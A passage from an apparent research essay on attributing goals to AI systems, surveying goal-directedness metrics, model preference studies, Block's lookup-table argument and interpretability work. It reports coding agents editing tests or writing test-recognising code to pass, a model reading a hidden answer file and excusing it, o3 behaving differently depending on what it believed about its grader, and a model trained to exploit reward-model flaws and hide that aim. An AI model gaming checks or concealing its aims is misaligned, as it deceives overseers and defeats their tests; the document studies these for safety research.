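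Asking a model about its goal isn't a reliable way to find out what it is. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, a model played a guessing game and sometimes read the file containing the answer. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when they asked it straight afterwards, but never when they showed it the same episode as an outside observer. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* took this as a sign that the model had no fixed motive to report. The model could also have had a stable motive and a tendency to excuse its own conduct, as people do.

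### What each position makes of the remaining ambiguity

Suppose researchers have run every test they safely can on the coding agent, and its behaviour still fits both wanting the pass and wanting the score. An interpretivist would ask whether the two goals lead to different behaviour in any possible situation. If they do, researchers may not know yet which attribution is better. If they don't, Dennett would say no deeper fact separates them. Belrose and Pope would agree, and would also think a difference matters little in practice if it appears only in situations the agent is unlikely to meet. A fictionalist could use whichever description was more convenient and regard neither as literally true.

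Representationalists hold that an agent's goal depends on what its inner state represents, so an agent could want the score and not the pass even if nothing it would ever do revealed this. On a teleological theory, the goal also depends on the agent's training, which might not favour either goal. The representationalist might then have to accept that the inner state is real but its content is somewhat vague, as Mathers suggested about the frog. Functionalists who define a goal's role by behaviour alone will side with Dennett, while those who include the agent's processing will want to examine that processing before deciding.

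On the role-play account, the agent may not have settled on either goal, just as the chatbot playing twenty questions hadn't settled on an object. It might be continuing the story of a character who could turn out to want either thing. If so, an experiment that forces the agent to choose would help create the goal it was meant to reveal. Researchers could check for this by repeating the experiment many times from the same starting point. An agent with a settled goal should nearly always make the same choice, whereas an unsettled one should go for the pass in some runs and the score in others, and then stick to that choice for the rest of the session.

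## How well goal attributions predict what AI systems do

Interpretivists hold that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps to predict what the system will do. How much it helps should be measurable, and two groups of researchers have developed numerical measures based on Dennett's intentional stance. One measure compares how well goals and mechanical rules predict behavior, and the other compares predictions based on goals with chance.

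### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. If the system is a device, a rule links what it observes directly to what it does. If it is an agent, it picks the actions that best achieve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

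P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, so neither explanation is favored just because one version of it happens to fit.

One experiment compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle on a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any one of the balloons. A device followed a fixed rule based only on the cell in front of it and its last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. Another triangle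 took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds still favoured the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule was unlikely to produce even an inefficient route to it.

These odds depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. A triangle that followed the walls was rated as almost certainly a device, though people might be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid walls. But the only goals considered were balloons, and an observer who added a goal about walls might have found the two explanations much closer in probability. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

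### Improvement over chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They write the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. For a single decision, the observer predicts that

P_β(action) ∝ exp(β × U(action))

This is the assumption of noisy rationality again, with an added number β for how reliably the system pursues the goal. If β is zero, the prediction is just a random guess. With *n* actions to choose from, the system's score is

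score = max over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(action taken) − log₂(1/*n*)]

Using the best value of β lets a system get credit for pursuing a goal imperfectly. When there are several decisions, their scores are summed, and the prediction for each action depends partly on what is likely to follow.

Suppose a mouse can run left or right, there is cheese on one side, and it runs towards the cheese 9 times in 10. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best β makes the predicted probability 0.9 as well, which requires exp(2β) = 9, so β is about 1.1. The average log₂ probability of the mouse's choices is then

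0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47

Random guessing gives −1, so the goal improves prediction by 0.53 bits per choice. The improvement is 1 bit for a mouse that always runs to the cheese and 0 for one that runs either way at random. MacDermott and colleagues calculate 0.28 bits for a mouse that runs to the cheese 8 times in 10.

The score measures how much attributing a goal to an agent shortens the description of its behaviour, per choice. This follows Dennett's account of real patterns, except that it doesn't count the length of the goal's own description. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and no system can score above zero for a goal it can't affect. But scores grow with the number of options. An agent that picks the one useful command out of 100 nine times in ten, and otherwise picks among the rest at random, scores about 5.5 bits. Comparing a coding agent's score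 directly with the mouse's would therefore be misleading.

### High scores for trivial goals

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 9 times in 10 also scores 0.53 bits for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. This mouse is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who wants such a system to score below zero can add a minus sign to its score.

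Trivial goals are harder to exclude. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals in terms of what happens in the world and leaving out the system's own actions. They see little point in scoring a language model on the goal of producing the text it produces. But some actions leave a record in the world. A coding agent that rewrites the expected answer out of habit whenever a test keeps failing could still get the maximum score for the goal of having the new answer in the test file.

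The goal-directedness measure also can't show that a coding agent wants a high score rather than just passing tests. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through another, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the further one. So if the agent can raise its score only by getting tests to pass, it will appear to want passing tests at least as much as a high score, even if it cares only about the score.

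A goal attribution can also predict well in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. The CoinRun agent would have scored highly for wanting the coin during training, but it later ran past the coin. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different surroundings.

Predicting behavior better than chance is a low standard for attributing a goal, since a habit also predicts behavior better than chance. To justify attributing a goal, an observer should check whether it predicts behavior better than a simple rule does, as Orseau and colleagues do. Neither their method nor MacDermott and colleagues' is ready for use on a coding agent. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running many alternative policies in the agent's environment, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for complex systems. Orseau and colleagues'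 method requires a reasonable list of simple rules the agent might be following, and nobody has such a list for a large language model.

### Abilities that models don't use

A system may do badly at a task because it isn't able to do better, however strongly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

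goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, but it builds a tower of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half the gain over random choice that its measuring ability allows.

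Everitt and colleagues tested a model on each part of the task separately to find out what it was capable of. Every measurement of a block had a random error of around 10%, but the model could measure any number of times. They first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made the same errors and chose the two blocks with the highest estimates. In other tasks, a model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with one action in five going wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appearing.

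The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most didn't fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

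Someone who assumed the models wanted to build the tallest tower would have predicted the kind of thing they did, but overestimated how hard they would try. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would compete with the goal in the prompt. The shortfall was fairly regular, with the models ranking in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so a model's score on one gives some idea of its score on another. These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

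In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it acts, on navigating a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was heading for the goal and not just repeating the same moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

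The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The best short description of this agent is probably that it wants to reach the goal and is also drawn to objects that usually matter in such puzzles. Someone who knew only about the goal would have predicted most of its moves, but not where it would make mistakes.

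### Preferences between outcomes

In both studies the goal came from the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had asked a model to have. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that

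P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

came as close as possible to the model's choices. Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability, using the normal distribution. If the fit is good, this is an economical description, because 1,000 numbers predict the model's choices for nearly 125,000 pairs.

The fit was better for larger models, partly because their preferences were less often circular, as when a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but for the largest models fewer than 1% were. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have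 emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

Their most widely discussed results are exchange rates, such as their calculation that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that such results came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as the midpoint of the scale, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

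Khan and colleagues also found that other preferences depended on how the questions were asked. They gave five models 180 survey questions and listed the possible answers in ascending or descending order, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another experiment, models judged pairs of job application letters that differed only in cultural tone. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first greatly changed how it rated letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, but hardly changed how it rated letters with different attitudes to hierarchy.

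GPT-4o's neutral answers don't refute the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. A person can sincerely say that all lives matter equally and still show a bias when forced to choose, and an AI system allocating scarce medicine might be forced to choose. But "it values Japanese lives ten times as much" is a bad summary of a model that refuses to rank lives whenever it can. A better prediction is that GPT-4o will call the lives equal if the format allows it, and will otherwise show a bias.

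The findings about wording also conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found that the utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. But their 500 outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth, and rewording a question is unlikely to make a model prefer that to a kayak. If most outcomes are far apart, the overall ranking can stay almost the same while many close comparisons change. Combining the answers from both orders of the options also hides some inconsistency, since a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent.

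*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports this kind of pattern when models answer in different deployment contexts. Rankings of 50 outcomes from different areas of life mostly stayed the same, but preferences between countries changed, and exchange rates moved by large factors. Exchange rates are bound to be fragile, because of how Mazeika and colleagues calculate them. They assume that the utility of saving *N* lives in country X is

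U_X(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*_X

where *a* can also differ between countries. If it is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in *b*)/*a*). Halving the difference in utility turns a rate of 10 to 1 into about 3 to 1, and doubling it gives 100 to 1.

Some apparent instability in models' preferences arises only because they were asked a different question. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), large models ranked films in much the same order when asked in different words which film they preferred, with correlations of about 0.84 to 0.88. When they were asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings fell to about 0.3. A film critic's answers would change too, so the drop is not evidence that the models lack preferences. Other differences are harder to explain this way. In *Temporal Preference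 Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely changed.

All these studies relied on models' stated preferences or ratings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 leading models by making them carry out the tasks they chose. The more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, and all 20 had similar preferences between tasks. This makes it less likely that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found existed only in what the models said. The study doesn't show whether a model would take extra steps to get the tasks it prefers, which is what alignment researchers would most like to know.

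### Goals in long tasks

A model chooses between two options in one step, but a coding agent may work for hundreds or thousands of steps and move away from its assigned goal along the way, which researchers call goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching for information they have already found, and agents that check others' work and reject results that already meet the goal. In both cases, a temporary subgoal has replaced the overall goal. An observer who knew only the overall goal would predict these agents badly, but could still predict them well after learning the subgoal.

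Other kinds of drift look more like forgetting. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the intention is missing from the text the model is now reading, from binding drift, in which the intention is there but the model has lost track of what it refers to. Suppose a coding agent is working on the wrong test after 800 steps. If the programmer's request has dropped out of the agent's record, repeating it should fix the problem. If the request is still there but the agent has confused two tests with similar names, the programmer may have to specify which one to fix. Neither mistake is a reason to think the agent wanted to fix the wrong test.

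Recent agents are better at keeping to a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and they mostly did so even under pressure to pursue something else. But when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued to drift. An agent that simply wanted profits should have returned to pursuing them as soon as it took over. In such cases, an observer would often do better to predict that the agent will continue the behaviour in the record, which is also what Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account predicts.

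### The instability objection

If a slight change in a prompt's wording makes a language model act quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to a single end. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this objection and also report a possible explanation for the instability. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), Raphaël Millière argues that current alignment training is shallow because it gives models behavioural tendencies that depend on the prompt, but no real ability to deliberate about norms.

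Suppose developers train a model to be helpful and to avoid causing harm, and a user then asks for dangerous instructions as part of a story. A model that deliberated would consider which norm matters more, and would usually reach the same decision however the user phrased the request. If the model only has two separate tendencies, the phrasing may determine whether it complies. If a model's apparent goals are a collection of such tendencies, attributing a single goal to it will give poor predictions whenever the tendencies conflict.

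Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply was that each conversation might be a separate agent. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein goes further, calling it misguided to look for one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model. Orseau and colleagues' method gives this idea some support. One of their triangles headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The method favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one when they assumed that an agent has only one goal, but it favoured the agent explanation by hundreds of trillions to one when they allowed an agent to change goals occasionally.

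But each change of goal makes the description longer, so this works only if changes are rare or easy to predict. If the prompt states the goal, an observer can read it there, and a new goal for each conversation adds almost nothing to the description. If the goal depends on whether a list of answers is in ascending or descending order, the observer needs an extra rule for every such quirk, and it soon becomes simpler to list the quirks and leave out the goals. The reply also gives little help to a developer who wants to predict what a model will do in new conversations, because past conversations are a guide to new ones only if the agents in them have something in common.

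Goldstein and Levinstein's second reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. This could explain why a model declines to rank human lives, or tries less hard after hearing that its answer doesn't matter, but it is hard to see how reversing a list of answers would change what pleases a user. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model may believe one thing and say another, so its inconsistent answers would be a sign that it is lying rather than that it has no beliefs. That could be true of some models, but without separate evidence of what a model believes, it would excuse any inconsistency. They recommend testing whether models keep the same strategies in games when the prompt changes, which would show whether a model has a coherent plan.

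### When a goal is the better description

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline between agents and devices, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. Their other example is a network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that can play at a high level by reacting to the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short and predicts a good deal about its moves. So a purely reactive system can be easier to predict from an attributed goal than from its mechanism, provided nobody has a short description of how it works.

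The same is true of coding agents while they work on a task. When *ImpossibleBench* made the tests read-only, some agents looked for another way to pass. An observer could have predicted this by assuming that the agents had the goal of passing, but not by assuming that they had a habit of editing tests. Goal-based prediction is most reliable when the prompt states the goal, the task is fairly short and the record contains no bad examples. It is much less reliable for a chatbot's opinions on close questions, where knowing the answer format helps more than knowing the chatbot's supposed values.

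Showing that a goal improves prediction is harder when no prompt mentions the goal, as with the desire for a high score. The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the improvement. The late version of the model broke its promise 87% or 9% of the time, depending on what it believed about the grader. An observer who attributed a fixed habit to the model could do no better than predict 48% in both cases. An observer who thought it wanted the grader's approval would expect the rates to differ, and predicting each one separately could reduce uncertainty by about 0.5 bits per choice. For the early version, whose rates were much closer together, the reduction would be only about 0.02 bits. Both observers need the measured rates to make these predictions, but only the second would have known in advance which rate would be higher.

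## What the internals of AI systems add

The two observers of o3 disagreed about what the model wanted, but both relied on its behavior. Researchers can also look inside a network, and their findings might contradict an attribution that has predicted well so far. It is harder to say what they could learn if the attribution already fits everything the system would do in any situation. Philosophers have argued about this using imaginary machines that behave perfectly but have very crude internal workings.

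### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A huge team of programmers writes out every conversation in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the person answers, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and continues this way for the rest of the hour.

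Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to Jones, a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way. He seems brilliant until someone finds out how he does it. Block accepts that Martians who think very differently from humans could be intelligent, but he rules out certain methods, including the machine's.

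Block was writing about intelligence, but the same design could imitate a goal, as in the coding agent with a stored rule for every situation. After two failed repairs, its rule is to edit the expected answer or, if the file is locked, to write code that recognises the test. Assuming that the agent wants the test to pass would predict its behaviour very accurately. By Dennett's test this pattern is fully real, because one sentence about a goal replaces much of an enormous list of rules. But the agent has no internal state that represents a passing test and helps to choose its commands.

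The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a similar case, described in Byrne's *Interpretivism*, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer holds a vast list of what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves just like a person. Peacocke says the body has no beliefs or desires and is only a "Martian marionette".

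### The size of the table

Block cites George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, the machine needs

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

recorded conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer remarks and arrives at a table with about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes.

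Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, one conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, however impractical it is. The same argument applies to Dennett, who says that being predictable in this way is all there is to having a belief. An interpretivist could make the weaker claim that everything in the actual world that is well interpreted as wanting something does want it. Block's machine doesn't refute this claim, because nobody can build the table, but the claim is no longer an account of what wanting is. The interpretivist could also require that the system not rely on a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this concedes his argument, because it is a condition on how the system works inside.

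Real AI systems are far too small to store Block's table of conversations. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough for only a minute fraction of the table. If it replies sensibly on almost any subject, it must be producing its replies in some way that takes less storage. It might still have no goals, because it could be using thousands of rules that each cover many situations, as Belrose and Pope expect. Block thought that a few small tables and a bag of tricks might be enough to imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person. McDermott answers that no known set of tricks makes the required table much smaller, and that anyone who found enough of them would be doing AI research.

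### What the table lacks

McDermott also doubts that the table must be as stupid as it looks. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules could in principle transform this program into a table, much as programmers speed up a calculation by storing its results. McDermott thinks we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the program. He suspects that people judge the machine by its simple lookup procedure and forget the table, which holds all the complexity.

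This is a fair warning, but the transformation might remove what mattered. A table of products gives the right answer to 7 × 8 without multiplying, and a table of commands might likewise give the right next command without wanting anything. McDermott's argument shows that we can't take the toaster verdict for granted, but it leaves open whether the verdict is true.

Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable too. He says the Martians and the distance are distractions, because shrinking the computer and putting it inside the body's head should make no difference. He also thinks interpretivism could survive even if Peacocke were right. The ideal interpreter could learn a few facts about a system's insides and refuse to attribute beliefs to anything that turned out to be a puppet. On this version, behaviour would normally settle what a system wants, but internal facts could sometimes overrule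 it. Byrne adds that Dennett and Davidson themselves see no need for the interpreter to look inside anyone's head.

The philosopher Robert Williams gives a more specific reason why the table has no beliefs or desires. He is an interpretivist, but he thinks each belief or desire must have its own inner state that helps cause the agent's behaviour, and the table has no such states. Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, objects that this requirement excludes too much. He imagines an early human who meets the requirement and a twin who doesn't, because the twin's behaviour comes from a network without separable states. The twin has the same experiences as the human and would act the same way in every situation. Someone who switched between the two designs every hour would never notice, so Pautz finds it implausible that they would keep gaining and losing all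 their beliefs.

Pautz's case is persuasive about the twin, who sees a tomato, reaches for it and surely believes that it is there. It is less helpful for AI because it relies heavily on the twin's conscious experiences. A coding agent may have no experiences, in which case only behaviour connects the two designs, and the original dispute was about whether behaviour is enough for a system to have goals. Still, Pautz's twin is a reason not to conclude that an AI has no goals merely because researchers can't find a separate component for each one.

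### Descriptions of goals and descriptions of algorithms

Real networks are somewhere between Block's table and a machine with a neatly labelled goal, so researchers need to know what to look for. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) argue that researchers mostly don't know. Saying that a model is deceiving someone describes its beliefs and aims, while interpretability research describes its algorithms, meaning which parts of the network respond to what and how they affect one another. Angelou and Smith think researchers could learn a lot more about a network's algorithms and still be unable to tell whether it was deceiving anyone, because nobody has worked out how the two descriptions fit together.

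Angelou and Smith call the most convenient possibility a simple correspondence, in which one variable in the algorithm matches one state of mind. Refusal seems to work like this in some models. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so they can read that variable to tell whether the model has decided to refuse. Angelou and Smith see no reason to expect every important state to match a single variable. A state might consist of several simpler ones, each with its own correlate. A network might also store the same fact in three slightly different ways and use whichever suits the wording of the question.

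A third possibility is that a state is tacit, meaning that it arises from the algorithm's operation without matching any part of it. In the Game of Life, a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid, although gliders are not part of the rule for switching cells on and off. Angelou and Smith's other example is a chess program that finds its moves by searching through possible continuations. No single fact about the search contains the program's knowledge that one move is better than another. They compare someone who looks for that knowledge to Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

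Goals can be tacit too. Dennett's well-known example is a chess computer that thinks it should get its queen out early. Suppose the program scores a position by adding up the value of its pieces and the number of squares they can reach. A queen in the open can reach more squares than any other piece, so the search keeps choosing moves that bring it out. No line of the program refers to bringing the queen out early. An engineer could make these moves less common by giving less weight to reachable squares, but that would also change how the program uses its rooks and bishops.

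A tacit goal therefore has causes that researchers can find and change, though they may be unable to change the goal without changing other things too. They can use this to distinguish agents that behave identically. Suppose three coding agents all work towards passing tests and would do the same thing in every situation. A researcher then edits one part of each.

| How the agent works | What the researcher edits | What changes afterwards |
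|---|---|---|
| A planner reads a stored goal | The goal, from "the test passes" to "the programmer knows about the fault" | The agent pursues the new goal in every project and finds new ways to achieve it |
| The goal is tacit in several general settings | One setting | Many choices shift a little, including some that have nothing to do with tests |
| A table lists a command for every situation | One entry | The agent acts differently in one situation |

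These differences do not appear in any record of the agents' ordinary behaviour. An interpretivist can say that all three agents wanted the same thing before the edit, and that the experiment shows only how each agent came to want it. But the differences matter for retraining the agents. Correcting the first agent in one project might correct it everywhere, whereas correcting the table would take an astronomical number of edits.

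The discovery of the refusal direction is the best reply to Angelou and Smith's pessimism. If some dangerous states have simple correlates, researchers can monitor those now, without a general theory of how goals relate to algorithms. Even a rough location is useful, such as knowing which half of a network produces a behaviour. Angelou and Smith object to plans that depend on every state having a simple correlate, not to the search itself. They suggest looking for the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling the user, modelling oneself and pursuing a goal over a long period. Even if researchers find all of these, an aim that leads to deception could still be tacit.

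### A board inside a network

Experiments on internals have produced much better evidence that networks represent the world than that they represent goals. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model that plays Othello but was never given the rules or shown a board. Researchers used probes to recover the board from its internals, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time about whether a square was black, white or blank. The researchers also trained the model without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible. The model did equally well in those games, which counts against the idea that it had memorised positions.

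The model relies on its internal representation of the board to choose moves, but that representation serves as a belief about the state of the game, not a goal. Training only required the model to continue lists of moves, and a network can track every piece without having a preference about who wins.

The experiment's results also depend on the concepts that researchers bring to it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the results differ greatly depending on whether researchers probe for black and white pieces or for the current player's and the opponent's pieces. A researcher who tried only black and white might have missed the network's simpler code. This risk is greater with goals, because nobody has a list of a network's goals to check a probe against.

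### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Good players think ahead, because boxes can't be pulled and one pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers hadn't given it a planning procedure or a model of how the game works.

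The researchers trained probes to read, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets many moves before the agent carried them out. When the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as if the agent had used the time to refine them. The network seemed to extend its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

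Bush and colleagues then wrote different routes into the activations, and the agent often followed them, even when they were longer than the route it would otherwise have taken. These routes are much closer to a goal than Othello-GPT's representation of the board is, because they represent what the agent is going to do and help cause it. The agent has something like an intention to push a certain box along a certain path.

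It is less clear that the agent represents its final aim of having every box on a target. Its planned routes end at targets, but the network might build them that way without a separate state that represents the finished puzzle as something to achieve. The aim would then be tacit, like the chess program's tendency to move its queen. A representationalist could count the planned route as a goal but deny that the agent wants to solve the puzzle, while an interpretivist would say that it plainly does. An experiment could narrow this disagreement. If researchers found an edit that made the network plan routes to some other kind of square, in levels it had never seen, they would have good evidence of a state that sets the aim.

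### Finding an objective that researchers had hidden

Unlike these two networks, the language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) could talk and was trained to hide its aim, which was to do whatever reward models score highly. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training in place of a human judge. Marks and Treutlein's team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to avoid admitting it, and asked other researchers to find the hidden aim.

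The trained model also exploited the five mistakes that this later training had left out. 47 separate habits wouldn't explain that, but an aim combined with what the model had learned from text about reward models would. So the model's behaviour was already good evidence of the aim, at least for people who knew which behaviour to check.

Four teams who didn't know the model's aim then investigated it, and three found the aim. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse auto-encoders, which pick out features in a model's activity. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data. The result suggests that access helps, but doesn't show how much of the help came from the internals, because the training data also contained strong clues.

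The auto-encoders helped by pointing investigators to reward models, a topic the investigators might not have thought to ask about. But a feature that is active when a model is processing information about reward models could occur in a model that has the aim of pleasing them or in one that only has information about them. The investigators needed the model's answers to tell the difference. The aim may also have been unusually easy to find, since the model had learned about it from documents that described it explicitly. An aim that developed gradually through ordinary reinforcement learning might not leave such a clear internal trace.

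### Traits that researchers can turn up and down

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked in a model's activations for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To find malice, they had the model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to be malicious and once with instructions not to be. They then averaged the activations for each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the activations, which they call a persona vector. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model's answers more malicious, and shifting them the opposite way made the answers less malicious.

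The vectors also help predict how training will change a model's behaviour. After further training on various datasets, some models became more malicious, more sycophantic or more prone to making things up. The correlation between a model's movement along a vector and the change in its behaviour ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Developers can therefore use the vectors to check whether new training data is likely to make a model worse in these ways.

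A persona vector strongly affects what a model does, but it doesn't specify an outcome for the model to pursue. A malicious person may want to ruin a colleague, burn down a house or just be rude, and a vector for malice doesn't distinguish between these aims. The experiment fits the role-play account well, since strengthening the malice vector looks like making one character more likely than another. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the altered model worked towards one particular harm by different means in different situations.

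The Sokoban agent therefore remains the best of these examples of a represented outcome that drives action, but it is a small network that plays one game. The hidden-objective study gives good behavioural evidence of an aim in a language model but only a partial view of the mechanism behind it. Nobody has yet looked inside a large language model, found a lasting goal that its trainers didn't know about, and shown that editing this goal makes the model pursue a different one just as flexibly.

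### Translating activity into text

Activation oracles, the language models that answer questions about another model's activations, are a newer approach. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them partly on questions about properties of the text the other model was reading, and partly on questions about the words that came before or after it. The oracles could then answer questions about models that had been given further training, including what harmful tendencies they had gained from it, even when the text the model was reading didn't mention those tendencies. On four such tasks the oracles matched or beat earlier methods that used internals, though their own training had included no activations from models altered in this way.

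An oracle is easier to use than a probe because nobody has to decide in advance which concept to look for. But it can produce a fluent answer even when the activations don't support one. It is also trained on human writing, which usually explains what people do by what they want, so when asked what a model is trying to achieve, it will probably name a goal even if the model's behavior comes from a set of habits. Investigators could test for this by giving the oracle activations from a system known to work by simple rules and checking whether it still reports a goal.

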